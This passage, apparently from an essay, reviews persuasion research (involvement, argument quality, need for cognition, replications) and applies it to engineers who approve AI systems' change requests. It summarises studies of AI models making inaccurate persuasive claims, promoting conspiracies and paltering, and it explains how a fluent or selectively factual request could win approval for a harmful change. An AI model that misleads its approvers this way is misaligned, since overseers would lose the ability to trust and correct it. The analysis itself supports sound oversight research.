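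Approvals depend more on judging an argument's strength than the desirability of the outcome. Nobody at the engineer's company doubts that merging duplicate records is desirable, and if the AI system announced that the change would erase account histories, she would refuse without much thought. She has to judge whether the records really are duplicates, which is a question of strength. She knows far more about databases than a student knows about the effects of exams, so she should do better than the Nijmegen readers, but these experiments don't show how much better.

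### Convincing, sound and true

Three properties of an argument are easy to confuse. An argument is *convincing* if it persuades its readers. It is *sound*, in the everyday sense used here, if its reasons would justify its conclusion, assuming they were accurate. Logicians also require the reasons to be true. The argument's claims are *true* if they match the facts.

The pretest measures the first property. The judges' checklist mostly concerns the second, as does Blair and Johnson's test, Hoffmann and Catrambone's starting point, which requires reasons to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Truth depends on facts outside the text, and the elaboration likelihood model doesn't guarantee it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo say that no attitude is correct in an absolute sense and that people judge correctness by their own standards. That is reasonable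 for opinions about exams, but whether two customer records belong to the same customer is a matter of fact.

Suppose the system asks to merge 412 pairs of records and gives one of two reasons. The good reason is that both records in every pair carry the same tax number, and no two customers share a tax number. The bad reason is that merging is common practice and will make the new table tidier. Suppose also that the engineer responds perfectly to argument quality, allowing every request that comes with the good reason and refusing the rest.

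| Request | The facts | Her decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and well argued | The records are duplicates with matching tax numbers | Allow | Invoices go out faster |
| True and badly argued | The records are duplicates | Refuse | A useful change waits |
| False and well argued | The "matching number" is a placeholder for missing tax numbers | Allow | Customers lose their account histories |
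| False and badly argued | The records belong to different customers | Refuse | No harm done |

Her sensitivity to argument quality is 100 points, the highest possible score, but she is right about only two of the four requests. The false but well-argued request reads exactly like the true one, so reading the sentence more closely won't help her tell them apart. She might catch the error if she remembers the placeholder. Otherwise she has to check the table.

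The value of her scrutiny therefore depends on the system as well as on her. Let *p* be the share of its safe requests that come with a good argument, and *q* the share of its harmful requests that do. An approver who responds perfectly to argument quality allows a fraction *p* of the safe changes and a fraction *q* of the harmful ones. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, she blocks 70% of the harmful changes. If both are 0.9, she allows 90% of the harmful changes, and her approval is no evidence that a change is safe. A system can have a high *q* without being deceptive, because one that has misread the tax-number column will explain a bad merge as fluently as a good one.

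### Persuasive AI and accurate AI

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the persuasiveness and accuracy of AI arguments in the same conversations. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

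Offering a lot of facts and evidence worked best of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the most persuasive models followed this strategy, a smaller proportion of their claims were accurate.

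| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Over the whole study, 81% of claims were still accurate. But in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

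The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no persuasive effect beyond that of the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. But the conditions that persuaded readers most were also among the least accurate, so readers did not protect themselves from false claims.

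It is unclear whether these people were judging the quality of the claims or counting them, because the researchers did not vary argument quality separately from quantity. Uninvolved readers in the 1984 exam experiment seemed to count, and these people may have done the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 follow-up, also suggests that quantity mattered. It reports that coached human experts could match an AI system once the system had to reply at human speed and length.

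The models in the political conversations were told to persuade, whereas a coding system asking for approval is normally told to finish a task, which should help the engineer. Training could blur that difference, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies from a group of openly available models for predicted persuasiveness, the models became 2.3 points more persuasive and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. A company that trained its system on which requests its engineers allowed might unintentionally get a similar, small trade-off.

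*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the false but well-argued request. In the study, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two shifts was not reliable. About 91% of the theories were false, and 26.5% of the model's claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. Even so, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

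Truth did have some advantages. Across all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the model did not argue as instructed, people rated the model slightly more favourably when it argued against the theories. Arguments against a theory also produced more very large changes of mind. When Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

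The remaining 4.6 points matter for approvals because the model could mislead without stating falsehoods. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. They distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims support. If the AI system reports that both records in each pair have the same customer name and city but omits that their tax numbers differ, the engineer could verify every claim in the request and still approve the wrong merge.

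Learning the correct answer makes people much better at telling a reliable model from an unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. True answers had an advantage over false ones only among people who were already confident. The engineer would be closer to the people without feedback, since a week might pass before a customer noticed the missing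 account history, and by then the engineer would have approved many more changes.

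## Three kinds of involvement and their different effects

In the exam experiment, involvement made students more responsive to the arguments, whereas older studies had usually found that it made people harder to persuade. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, argue that these results differ because researchers had studied different motives under one name. They distinguish three ways in which an issue can become linked to a person's idea of herself:

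- **Value-relevant involvement** comes from a link to lasting values, such as beliefs about how people should live. Experimenters rarely create this link. In ten of the 15 studies that Johnson and Eagly found, they sorted people by their existing attitudes, for example by how important they said an issue was. In three others they gave more and less involved people different issues.
- **Outcome-relevant involvement** comes from a link to a goal that the person expects to reach fairly soon, mainly by her own efforts, such as a degree. The usual method is the one Petty and colleagues used, in which a new exam would start either next year or in ten years. Other experimenters described a change at the students' own university or at a distant one.
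- **Impression-relevant involvement** comes from expecting other people to know and judge one's opinion. Experimenters typically tell some students that they will later discuss the topic with others. Chaiken's first experiment did this, so it tested a different motive from the one in the exam experiment.

The theory behind value-relevant involvement goes back to Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues, who divided the possible positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those she rejects and those that leave her neutral. As an issue matters more to her, she rejects more positions and is neutral about fewer. If a mildly interested person rejects three of eleven possible positions on the death penalty and a committed opponent rejects eight, a message arguing for some other view is much more likely to propose something the opponent rejects, and so less likely to persuade her. Sherif, Kelly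 and colleagues found in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* that involvement was related to the priority a person's own group gave to its values, and that more involved people made coarser distinctions when judging beliefs about that group.

Value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement are not always easy to tell apart. In one experiment, students at the University of California, Riverside, read about a rise in tuition fees that would have cost them money. But Johnson and Eagly classed the study as value-relevant, because fees had become a political cause and students had marched on the State Capitol.

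Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, tested whether the three kinds can be told apart in people's own answers. They asked 283 students how far they agreed with statements about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. For the death penalty, one statement was about whether the student's position reflected who she was (value-relevant), another about whether changes in the law would affect her (outcome-relevant), and another about whether people might judge her for her opinion (impression-relevant). After Cho and Boster dropped one statement that fitted badly, the answers fell into the three expected groups. Outcome-relevant involvement was more strongly associated with seeking information about a topic than the other two kinds were. For jeans and toothpaste, however, the three kinds overlapped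 so much that they might all reflect a single general involvement, and a test of that possibility was inconclusive.

### Large consequences for strangers

None of these definitions includes stakes. A decision can have enormous consequences without affecting the goals, values or reputation of the person who makes it.

The students' answers about the death penalty come close to this case. The law decides whether some people live, but most students had little reason to expect it to change their own lives. They saw a much weaker connection to their own futures for the death penalty than for abortion, averaging 3.8 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 across Cho and Boster's seven statements about outcomes. They connected the death penalty with their values almost as strongly as abortion, averaging 4.4 and 4.6 on the statements about values.

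Approvers can be in the same position. When a clerk must approve a £40,000 payment from a customer's account, the stakes are high, but the clerk loses nothing if the money goes to the wrong person. His employer could give him an outcome of his own to care about by disciplining clerks who approve bad payments, but that outcome would be avoiding blame. If following the procedure protects him from blame, he still has no personal reason to check whether the payment is right.

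An engineer approving a change to code that she wrote and maintains has the opposite combination. If the change fails, she will spend her weekend repairing it, so she has outcome-relevant involvement even if the code only formats a weekly report that few people read. She may also be proud of her design, which would give her a position to defend if the AI system proposes to replace it.

Under Johnson and Eagly's definition, a manager who knows that a committee will review her decision has impression-relevant involvement only if she does not know the committee's opinion. People who know the opinion of someone they are about to meet tend to move towards it in advance, and other experiments found that they move back if the experimenter cancels the discussion. A manager who knows that the committee likes the AI system may therefore approve a change partly because of the committee's opinion, and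 not because the reasons given for the change convinced her.

Value-relevant involvement arises if, for example, an AI system asks to search employees' private messages for a leaked password and the approver believes that employers should never read such messages. The research mostly covers cases like this, in which a message opposes what the person already thinks. Johnson and Eagly removed the experimental conditions in which messages agreed with people's views, so their results do not cover an approver whose values favour the action. Such an approver, for example someone who feels strongly about fraud, might be too quick to accept a request to freeze a suspect's account.

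Merely having to give an opinion does not count as involvement in this sense. Johnson and Eagly left out an advertising study that called people highly involved because the experimenter had told them to form an attitude towards a brand. An approver always has a similar instruction, to allow or refuse, but it does not connect the decision to anything she cares about.

### What the pooled studies show

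Johnson and Eagly carried out a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They included 38 studies in which people read, heard or watched a message containing arguments, and counted two of them under two kinds of involvement. For each study they calculated an effect size:

*d* = (average persuasion with high involvement − average persuasion with low involvement) ÷ standard deviation

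*d* is positive when involved people were more persuaded than uninvolved people and negative when they were less persuaded. A *d* of −0.48 means that the average involved person was about half a standard deviation less persuaded than the average uninvolved person. Johnson and Eagly gave more weight to the more precise results. They also had 182 students rate the strength of the arguments, so they could classify messages as strong or weak even in studies that had not varied argument strength.

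| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |

The overall effect of outcome-relevant involvement is close to zero because involved people agreed more than uninvolved people after strong arguments and less after weak ones.

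The last column estimates how much involvement adds to sensitivity to argument quality. Let *H* and *L* stand for average persuasion with high and low involvement, and let the subscripts *s* and *w* stand for strong and weak arguments. Then:

(*H*ₛ − *L*ₛ) − (*H*𝓌 − *L*𝓌) = (*H*ₛ − *H*𝓌) − (*L*ₛ − *L*𝓌)

The left side is the difference between two effect sizes in the table. The right side is involved people's sensitivity minus uninvolved people's sensitivity. Outcome-relevant involvement therefore added roughly 0.57 standard deviations to the gap between strong and weak arguments. The figure is approximate because some studies contributed to only one of the two columns.

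The corresponding 0.30 for value-relevant involvement is less trustworthy. Johnson and Eagly split every study that varied the arguments into separate results, but the 15 value-relevant studies produced only 15 results, so none of them can have varied the arguments. The 0.30 therefore comes from comparing studies that used better arguments with studies that used worse ones, and these may have differed in other ways too. The firmer finding is that value-involved people were less persuaded even when the arguments were strong.

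The impression-relevant result is weak evidence because it comes from only five studies. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.33 to −0.01. Johnson and Eagly had expected people who anticipate an audience to prefer a moderate position they can defend, whatever the arguments. Leippe and Elkin varied outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement in one experiment, and their results supported the distinction between them. A similar experiment by Neises found less distinct effects, and the resistance disappeared when Neises cancelled the expected discussion.

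The outcome-relevant finding is more consistent for strong arguments than for weak ones. Johnson and Eagly had to remove one unusual result out of 18 for the strong-argument results to agree with one another, which raised the average to 0.41. The removed result came from a study that used arguments about essay exams, which students knew from experience, and Johnson and Eagly suggest that this experience outweighed any argument. For weak arguments, they had to remove four of the 17 results, and the average shrank to −0.21. One of the four was the razor experiment, which had an unusually large effect.

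Johnson and Eagly suggest why weak arguments may produce less consistent results. A strong argument gives a careful reader a reason to change her mind, but a weak one may only leave her unsure, so she waits for better information. A student can stay undecided about a proposed exam, but the engineer with the customer database has to click allow or refuse. She protects the customers if she refuses whenever the reasons leave her unsure, but not if she allows anything in which she finds no definite fault.

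### Who ran the experiments

Johnson and Eagly were surprised that argument strength explained less of the variation among the outcome-relevant results than among the value-relevant ones, because the theory about strong and weak arguments came from outcome-relevant research. When they looked through the individual results, they found the expected pattern mainly in studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates.

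| Outcome-relevant studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty, Cacioppo and associates | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The confidence intervals for both of the other researchers' averages include zero. The figure of 0.13 means only that involved people in their studies were hardly more sensitive to the arguments than uninvolved people were, not that involved people ignored the arguments.

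Johnson and Eagly formed the groups after seeing the results, which makes finding a difference easier than predicting one in advance. They also put Leippe and Elkin's study, which had very large effects, in the first group because Leippe, like Petty and Cacioppo, had earned a doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s. But the difference between the groups was highly significant for both strong and weak arguments, and the main result hardly changed when they moved that study to the other group or left it out.

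They tested two explanations, and neither worked:

- **Stronger contrasts between arguments.** If Petty and Cacioppo's group had written better strong arguments or worse weak ones, the 182 student raters should have noticed. The raters saw a similar difference between strong and weak arguments in both groups' messages. The original participants might still have judged the arguments differently.
- **Less familiar issues.** People who know an issue well might be harder to move, so the other researchers might have chosen more familiar ones. But 15 of the 20 studies used issues that students knew little about, and the other five were split between the groups, two and three.

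Two further explanations remained open. Petty and Cacioppo's group may have been better at making students feel involved, even though its procedures looked much like everyone else's. Johnson and Eagly could not tell, because eight of the 20 studies did not check whether the manipulation had worked. The group may also have left weaker results unpublished, while researchers less committed to the theory were willing to report them. Under the first explanation, 1.14 is a fair estimate of the effect of strong involvement, but under the second, the true effect is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

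Johnson and Eagly also caution that they were not testing the elaboration likelihood model. Petty and Cacioppo care more about the difference between strong and weak arguments at each level of involvement than about the difference between levels of involvement for each kind of argument. This distinction matters less if every study supplies all four group averages, because the equation above shows that both comparisons then give the same answer about how much involvement increases sensitivity to argument quality.

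The outcome-relevant studies also covered a narrow range of topics. Sixteen of the 20 concerned college policies, and 11 of those concerned the same proposal for a comprehensive exam. Three tested advertisements, and one dealt with a social policy. Even if every experiment had succeeded, they would mostly have shown that students think harder about proposals that would soon affect them at university.

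*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, reports two experiments in which outcome-relevant involvement widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments only among people who knew little about the topic. In the first experiment students described their own knowledge, and in the second the experimenter varied it. The dissertation concludes that this kind of involvement may have this effect only while opinions are still easy to change.

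Unlike the students who knew little, an experienced engineer knows a great deal about databases. If she has already decided that automatic merges are safe, a personal reason to care might not make her more responsive to the quality of the reasons in the next request. But she has probably never thought about these 412 pairs of records, so her opinion of this merge may be as unformed as a student's opinion of a new exam. The experiments did not separate general knowledge of a subject from a settled view about the particular case.

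### A separate kind, or strong concern plus bias?

Petty and Cacioppo contested the division into three kinds in a 1990 article. They regarded their kind of involvement as the same thing Sherif had studied. In 1986, they allowed that their predictions might fail when an issue is tied to a person's central values, because the person's interest is then so intense. The elaboration likelihood model can explain the value-relevant results as strong personal relevance plus biased thinking, without a separate kind of involvement. People who care intensely about abortion usually know a lot about it and have held their position for years. They are motivated to think about an opposing message, but their knowledge and beliefs lead them to more objections than supporting thoughts, so the extra thinking makes them resist.

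Johnson and Eagly acknowledged this reading in 1989 but preferred their own for several reasons. If involvement reduced persuasion in the older studies only because the arguments were weak, the researchers must commonly have written weak messages, which seems unlikely. The 182 raters judged the arguments in value-relevant studies slightly stronger on average (8.5 on a 15-point scale) than those in outcome-relevant studies (8.1). Value-relevant involvement also reduced persuasion when arguments were strong, whereas outcome-relevant involvement increased it. Johnson and Eagly thought that merging the kinds of involvement would require untested assumptions about how people process messages, though they called their own view provisional.

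Their first reason addresses the suggestion that older researchers used weak arguments, but not the suggestion that involved people were biased. Nine of the 15 value-relevant studies used issues that people knew a lot about, and in three more the involved and uninvolved groups differed in how much they knew about the issues they read about. Most of the outcome-relevant studies used issues that students knew little about. Differences in knowledge could therefore explain why the two kinds of involvement had different effects. Johnson and Eagly reply that researchers had varied value-relevant involvement in so many ways that no single hidden factor is likely to explain all the results. But sorting people by how much they care and choosing hotly debated issues would both tend to pick out people who know more and have firmer opinions, so one hidden factor could affect most of the studies.

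A better test would link an unfamiliar issue to people's values while keeping their knowledge and prior opinions the same. If the link alone made people resist strong arguments, Johnson and Eagly would be right that value-relevant involvement is distinct. Only two of the 15 studies tried to create such a link experimentally.

The answer would affect how a company chooses its approvers. If bias comes from knowledge and an established position, the company could give a sensitive request to someone who shares the usual approver's values but has never taken a side on the issue. If the values themselves cause the bias, that person would be biased too.

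### Careful and biased at once

Both sides accept that an involved person can think hard and still be biased. The motives that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe help explain how. People who want to be accurate, defend a position or make an impression may think equally hard, but about different reasons.

Suppose an approver has four reasons for a change and four against it, and that two reasons on each side would prove unsound if she checked them. (The numbers are invented.)

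| Approver | Reasons she checks | Reasons left for | Reasons left against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be accurate | All eight | 2 | 2 |
| Wants the change | The four against, twice each | 4 | 2 |
| Opposes the change | The four for, twice each | 2 | 4 |

All three approvers make eight checks, and none accepts a reason she has found unsound. Yet the second finds twice as many reasons for the change as against it, and the third finds the reverse. Each could honestly say she had looked into the matter carefully.

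Johnson and Eagly infer that outcome-involved people thought in a relatively open-minded way. Most of the outcome-relevant studies recorded people's thoughts, and several found that involvement made those thoughts more favourable after strong arguments and more unfavourable after weak ones. They argue that value-involved people must have thought more defensively, because they resisted even very strong arguments. The evidence for this is less direct, because it rests on how far people were persuaded, and few of the value-relevant studies measured how people interpreted or judged the messages.

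The exam experiment gives some evidence that self-interest doesn't always prevent fair thinking. Students facing an exam next year had a reason to reject it, yet the strong arguments persuaded them. Johnson and Eagly note that the threat of an exam might have made these students more hostile to it before they heard any arguments. Petty and colleagues found no such effect, but they tested only 18 students and could easily have missed one. The students also wanted to avoid the exam, whereas an engineer who needs the AI system's change to go through before a release wants to approve it. Bias would therefore make her less likely to refuse a bad request.

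Leippe and Elkin's findings suggest that people who expect an audience may read closely more to find information they can use in a discussion than to learn whether the message is right. The manager facing a review might learn enough about a proposed change to answer the committee's questions without deciding whether the reasons for it are sound. Johnson and Eagly's students could also choose a moderate position, but a manager who can only allow or refuse the change may instead look for the decision that is easier to defend.

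The usual test for scrutiny, which measures the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments, cannot detect bias of this kind. In the invented example used earlier, involved people agreed with 76% of strongly argued proposals and 40% of weakly argued ones, a gap of 36 points. If approvers started from the same rates, and wanting a change made them 20 points more likely to approve any request, they would approve 96% of strongly argued requests and 60% of weakly argued ones. The gap would still be 36 points, but they would now approve most of the requests that careful readers ought to refuse.

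## Replications, small effects and rival explanations

The exam and razor experiments had fewer than 200 students each, and Johnson and Eagly could not rule out that researchers had left weaker results unpublished. Large replications help with both problems, especially if researchers *preregister* them by setting the plan before they collect data.

The large replications in this field test a claim that is easy to confuse with the one about involvement:

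- **The involvement claim.** The gap between strong and weak arguments widens when an issue affects the reader personally.
- **The need-for-cognition claim.** The gap is wider among people who enjoy effortful thought. Psychologists call this liking *need for cognition*, treat it as a lasting trait and measure it with a questionnaire.

An engineer who does logic puzzles for fun may be approving a change to another team's database, while one who hates long documents may be approving a change that could take up her weekend. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that both will scrutinise the change more than they otherwise would, the first because that engineer enjoys thinking and the second because the outcome affects her, but either prediction could be false and the other true.

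### One exam proposal at twenty universities

A 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris is an important source of the need-for-cognition claim. They invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the questionnaire and gave them strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their own university. Students rated the strong arguments as better, and the difference was much larger among those who enjoyed thinking.

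Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment with 2,365 students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada. It was one of ten effects they tested, mainly to see whether psychological effects change over a semester. Strong arguments again received higher ratings than weak ones (p < .001), but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the gap (p = .72). Analysed separately, nine of the 20 sites showed a reliable preference for the strong arguments, and none showed a reliable effect of need for cognition on that preference.

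This test in *Many Labs 3* did not vary involvement, because everyone in the analysis read about an exam at their own university. A reader could still take it for a failed test of the involvement claim, since *Many Labs 3* describes it under the title of Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 article on issue involvement. A technical fault showed about 200 students a proposal for another university, which is close to the low-involvement condition in some older studies, but Ebersole and colleagues left those students out.

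They considered several reasons why the effect might have failed to appear:

- **A short questionnaire.** They used six questions where the original scale had 34, and the answers were less consistent (a reliability of .67 against .87, where 1 is perfect). A noisier measure hides real differences. But noise of that size should cut the variation an effect explains by only about a quarter, and this effect almost vanished.
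- **Middling scorers.** The 1983 experiment left out the middle third of students. When Ebersole and colleagues analysed only the top and bottom thirds, the effect was still missing (p = .29).
- **A weaker contrast between the arguments.** The gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments was about 2.4 standard deviations in 1983 and about 0.4 in the replication. If most readers barely notice a difference, keen readers have little to be keener about. Yet the sites with a wider gap tended, if anything, to show a smaller effect of need for cognition.

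The replication's main analysis used students' ratings of how good the arguments were, not their agreement with the exam. Rating arguments may make people think about arguments they would otherwise have ignored. The 1983 experiment used such ratings too, so the ratings can't explain why the results differ, but they limit what either experiment shows about agreement.

### Changing the protocol

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that earlier research pointed to possible limitations in the procedure of the *Many Labs 3* replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them and found the effect of need for cognition with a revised procedure but not with the *Many Labs 3* procedure.

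Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, praised this exchange as a model of scientific criticism and repeated the new experiment with 1,219 people in nine places. They also found the effect with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller. The last column of the table gives the share of variation in people's responses that the effect explains, excluding variation due to other effects.

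| Experiment | People | Did need for cognition widen the gap? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 original | 114 | Yes | 17% |
| *Many Labs 3* | 2,365 | No | 0.005% |
| Nine-site replication, revised procedure | 1,219 | Yes | 2.4% |

The nine-site replication did not confirm that the revised procedure works better than the old one, because the effect of need for cognition was not reliably larger under the revised procedure (p = .135). Chaiken's first experiment had the same problem. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples, for practical reasons.

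The procedures may not be equally good. The confidence interval from *Many Labs 3* ends at about 0.2% of the variation, and the one from the nine-site replication starts at about 0.6%, so chance would not easily explain the difference. The procedure is an obvious possible cause, although the students and the measures may have differed too. Comparing two procedures takes far more people than detecting an effect with one, and 1,219 may have been too few.

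Someone who looked up the 1983 experiment in FORRT's online atlas of replications could miss most of this. The entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists only *Many Labs 3* and records its outcome as "mixed".

### What an effect of this size means

Ebersole and colleagues report the size of the effect in the nine-site replication as *f*² = 0.025, where

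*f*² = variation the effect explains ÷ variation that remains unexplained

Need for cognition's influence on the gap between strong and weak arguments accounts for 2.5 units of variation for every 100 left unexplained. If half the readers see each message, this means the gap grows by about 2 × √0.025, or 0.32 standard deviations, for each standard deviation of need for cognition. Purely as an illustration, the next table combines this figure with the average gap in *Many Labs 3* (0.37). Its last column shows how often the strong message would get the higher rating if one reader saw it and another reader of the same type saw the weak one, where chance is 50%.

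| Need for cognition | Strong minus weak, in standard deviations | Strong message rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.05 | 52% |
| Average | 0.37 | 60% |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 | 69% |

On these figures, a company that chose its approvers by questionnaire would get somewhat better judgments over thousands of requests. But it would learn little about any one engineer, and even the keenest readers would often rate a bad case above a good one. Researchers also wrote the arguments in these experiments to differ in quality. Nobody selects an AI system's reasons that way, so good and bad requests may be harder to tell apart in practice.

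An effect this small is also easy to miss. A study needs about 315 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 114 people drawn at random, the chance is about 40%, and recruiting only high and low scorers, as in 1983, would raise it to about 50%. Small studies that do detect a small effect usually overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate reaches statistical significance. If involvement widened the gap by no more than this, an involvement experiment the size of the 1981 exam study, with 145 students, would also have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

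### Evidence on involvement itself

A search found no large preregistered test of the involvement claim, though a more thorough one might. The evidence therefore comes from smaller experiments and from analyses that pool them, including Johnson and Eagly's, in which the effect came mainly from one research group's studies.

Christopher Carpenter published a newer meta-analysis in 2015. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a reference page for students, reports that its 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's main prediction. This is encouraging for the model, but the prediction is that argument quality matters more whenever people think more, for whatever reason, and involvement is only one possible reason. Pooling also cannot recover results that researchers never published. If failed experiments were less likely to be published, the pooled estimate would be precise but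 too high.

*Many Labs 3* is indirect evidence that the effect of involvement may now be smaller. Its students read about an exam at their own university, which should have involved them at least a little, and strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.37 standard deviations. The gap among involved students in the 1981 exam experiment was about 1.1. The comparison is loose because the first figure comes from ratings of the arguments and the second from agreement. But if the gap between strong and weak arguments of this type is smaller than it was forty years ago, there is less of a difference for involvement to increase.

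In later experiments, the effect of involvement depended on why people were reading. Involvement made students scrutinise a message more when they read to gain knowledge, which matches the classic experiments, but less when they read for entertainment. A plausible explanation is that people reading for fun want a rest from their own concerns, so they don't welcome a message about themselves. An engineer reading approval requests has neither goal and may just want to get back to work, so it isn't obvious which group of students she would resemble.

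A recent experiment with 395 students varied both their involvement and the emotions an argument appealed to. Highly involved students judged the arguments to be stronger on average, but this doesn't show whether they were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They may have found every argument more convincing because they cared more about the issue, without scrutinising any of them more closely.

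### Stiff's capacity model

Some critics accept most of the experimental results but reject the explanation of what readers are doing. Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, objected that the 1981 version of Petty and Cacioppo's model seemed to allow people only to judge arguments or respond to cues, not both. He asked why someone who cares a great deal would not work harder and do both.

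Stiff traced the forced choice to older theories of attention, in which the mind handles one stream of information at a time. Experiments had undermined those theories. In one, listeners had to detect a digit among sounds. They responded about 115 milliseconds faster when told in advance which digit to expect, whether they heard one sound or two at once. If they had been checking sounds one at a time, the improvement should have doubled with two.

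He proposed instead to build on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who treated attention as a limited supply that stretches when a task demands more. An easy task leaves spare capacity for other things. As the main task gets harder, the supply grows, but by less than the demand, until almost nothing is left over. Stiff applied this to a persuasive message:

1. With low involvement, people have capacity to spare but little wish to use it, so arguments and cues both have small effects.
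2. With moderate involvement, people pay more attention to everything and have room for both, so both have larger effects.
3. With high involvement, the main task takes nearly all the capacity. People must choose, and they choose the arguments because those are more useful for getting the answer right.

Some invented numbers show the pattern.

| Involvement | Effort spent on arguments | Capacity left over | Effort spent on cues |
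|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Moderate | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| High | 65 | 5 | 5 |

The effect of arguments should therefore rise steadily with involvement, while the effect of cues should rise and then fall. Stiff's meta-analysis of earlier studies supported both predictions, with evidence as the argument and source credibility as the cue. He had also expected knowledge to make people more efficient at using evidence, but people who knew more about a topic were not more influenced by evidence.

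The rise and fall in the effect of cues is difficult to test. Simply Psychology points out that most experiments compare only a high and a low condition, although Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum. In the table, an experimenter would find that involvement strengthens cues when comparing low with moderate involvement, weakens them when comparing moderate with high, and has no effect when comparing low with high. Pooling studies can cover the middle levels, but the studies may differ in more than involvement. In one study that Stiff describes, the highly involving topic was the federal budget and the uninvolving one was British royalty.

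Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can reply that its 1986 version lets arguments and cues both have some effect. They can also explain why cue effects peak at moderate involvement, because a moderately thoughtful person may use facts about a source to decide how closely to read. Stiff's objection applies better to a strict reading of the two routes than to this version. But his model still makes the bolder prediction that a modest increase in involvement should make cues more powerful.

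The engineer approving a high-stakes request may worry somewhat about customers losing their account histories, but less than she would about a threat to her own work. Under the elaboration likelihood model, her concern should usually reduce the influence of the system's reputation. Under Stiff's model, it could increase that influence, because she would now pay attention to the reputation as well as the reasons. Even great concern might not stop the reputation from influencing her, because a one-sentence request takes so little capacity to process. In Chaiken's experiment, a likable administrator still influenced involved students when he gave only two arguments, which fits this prediction.

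Kahneman's research also gives reason to doubt that stakes alone produce effort. In an experiment that Stiff describes, people did easy memory tasks or harder addition tasks for varying rewards and penalties, and the researchers measured effort by how far participants' pupils widened. People put more effort into the harder tasks. Larger rewards had only a small effect, and only on the easy task. These tasks are very different from approvals, but if approvals worked similarly, the engineer's effort would depend more on what the request required her to do than on the consequences of a mistake.

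Another experiment Stiff cites paid people for tracking a moving target while they also watched for lights. The payment improved their tracking but made them worse at spotting the lights. An engineer's main task is usually the work she is trying to finish, and the approval request interrupts it. High stakes for the release might therefore draw her attention to the release and away from the request, even though approving it could do more damage.

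### The unimodel

In 1999, Kruglanski and Thompson proposed a more radical alternative, the *unimodel*, in which arguments and cues are both evidence. People reason from both in the same way, by applying an "if … then" rule to a fact. For example, someone may conclude that a claim is probably right because an expert made it and experts are usually right. Someone checking a customer database may conclude that two records are duplicates because they share a tax number and records with the same tax number belong to the same customer.

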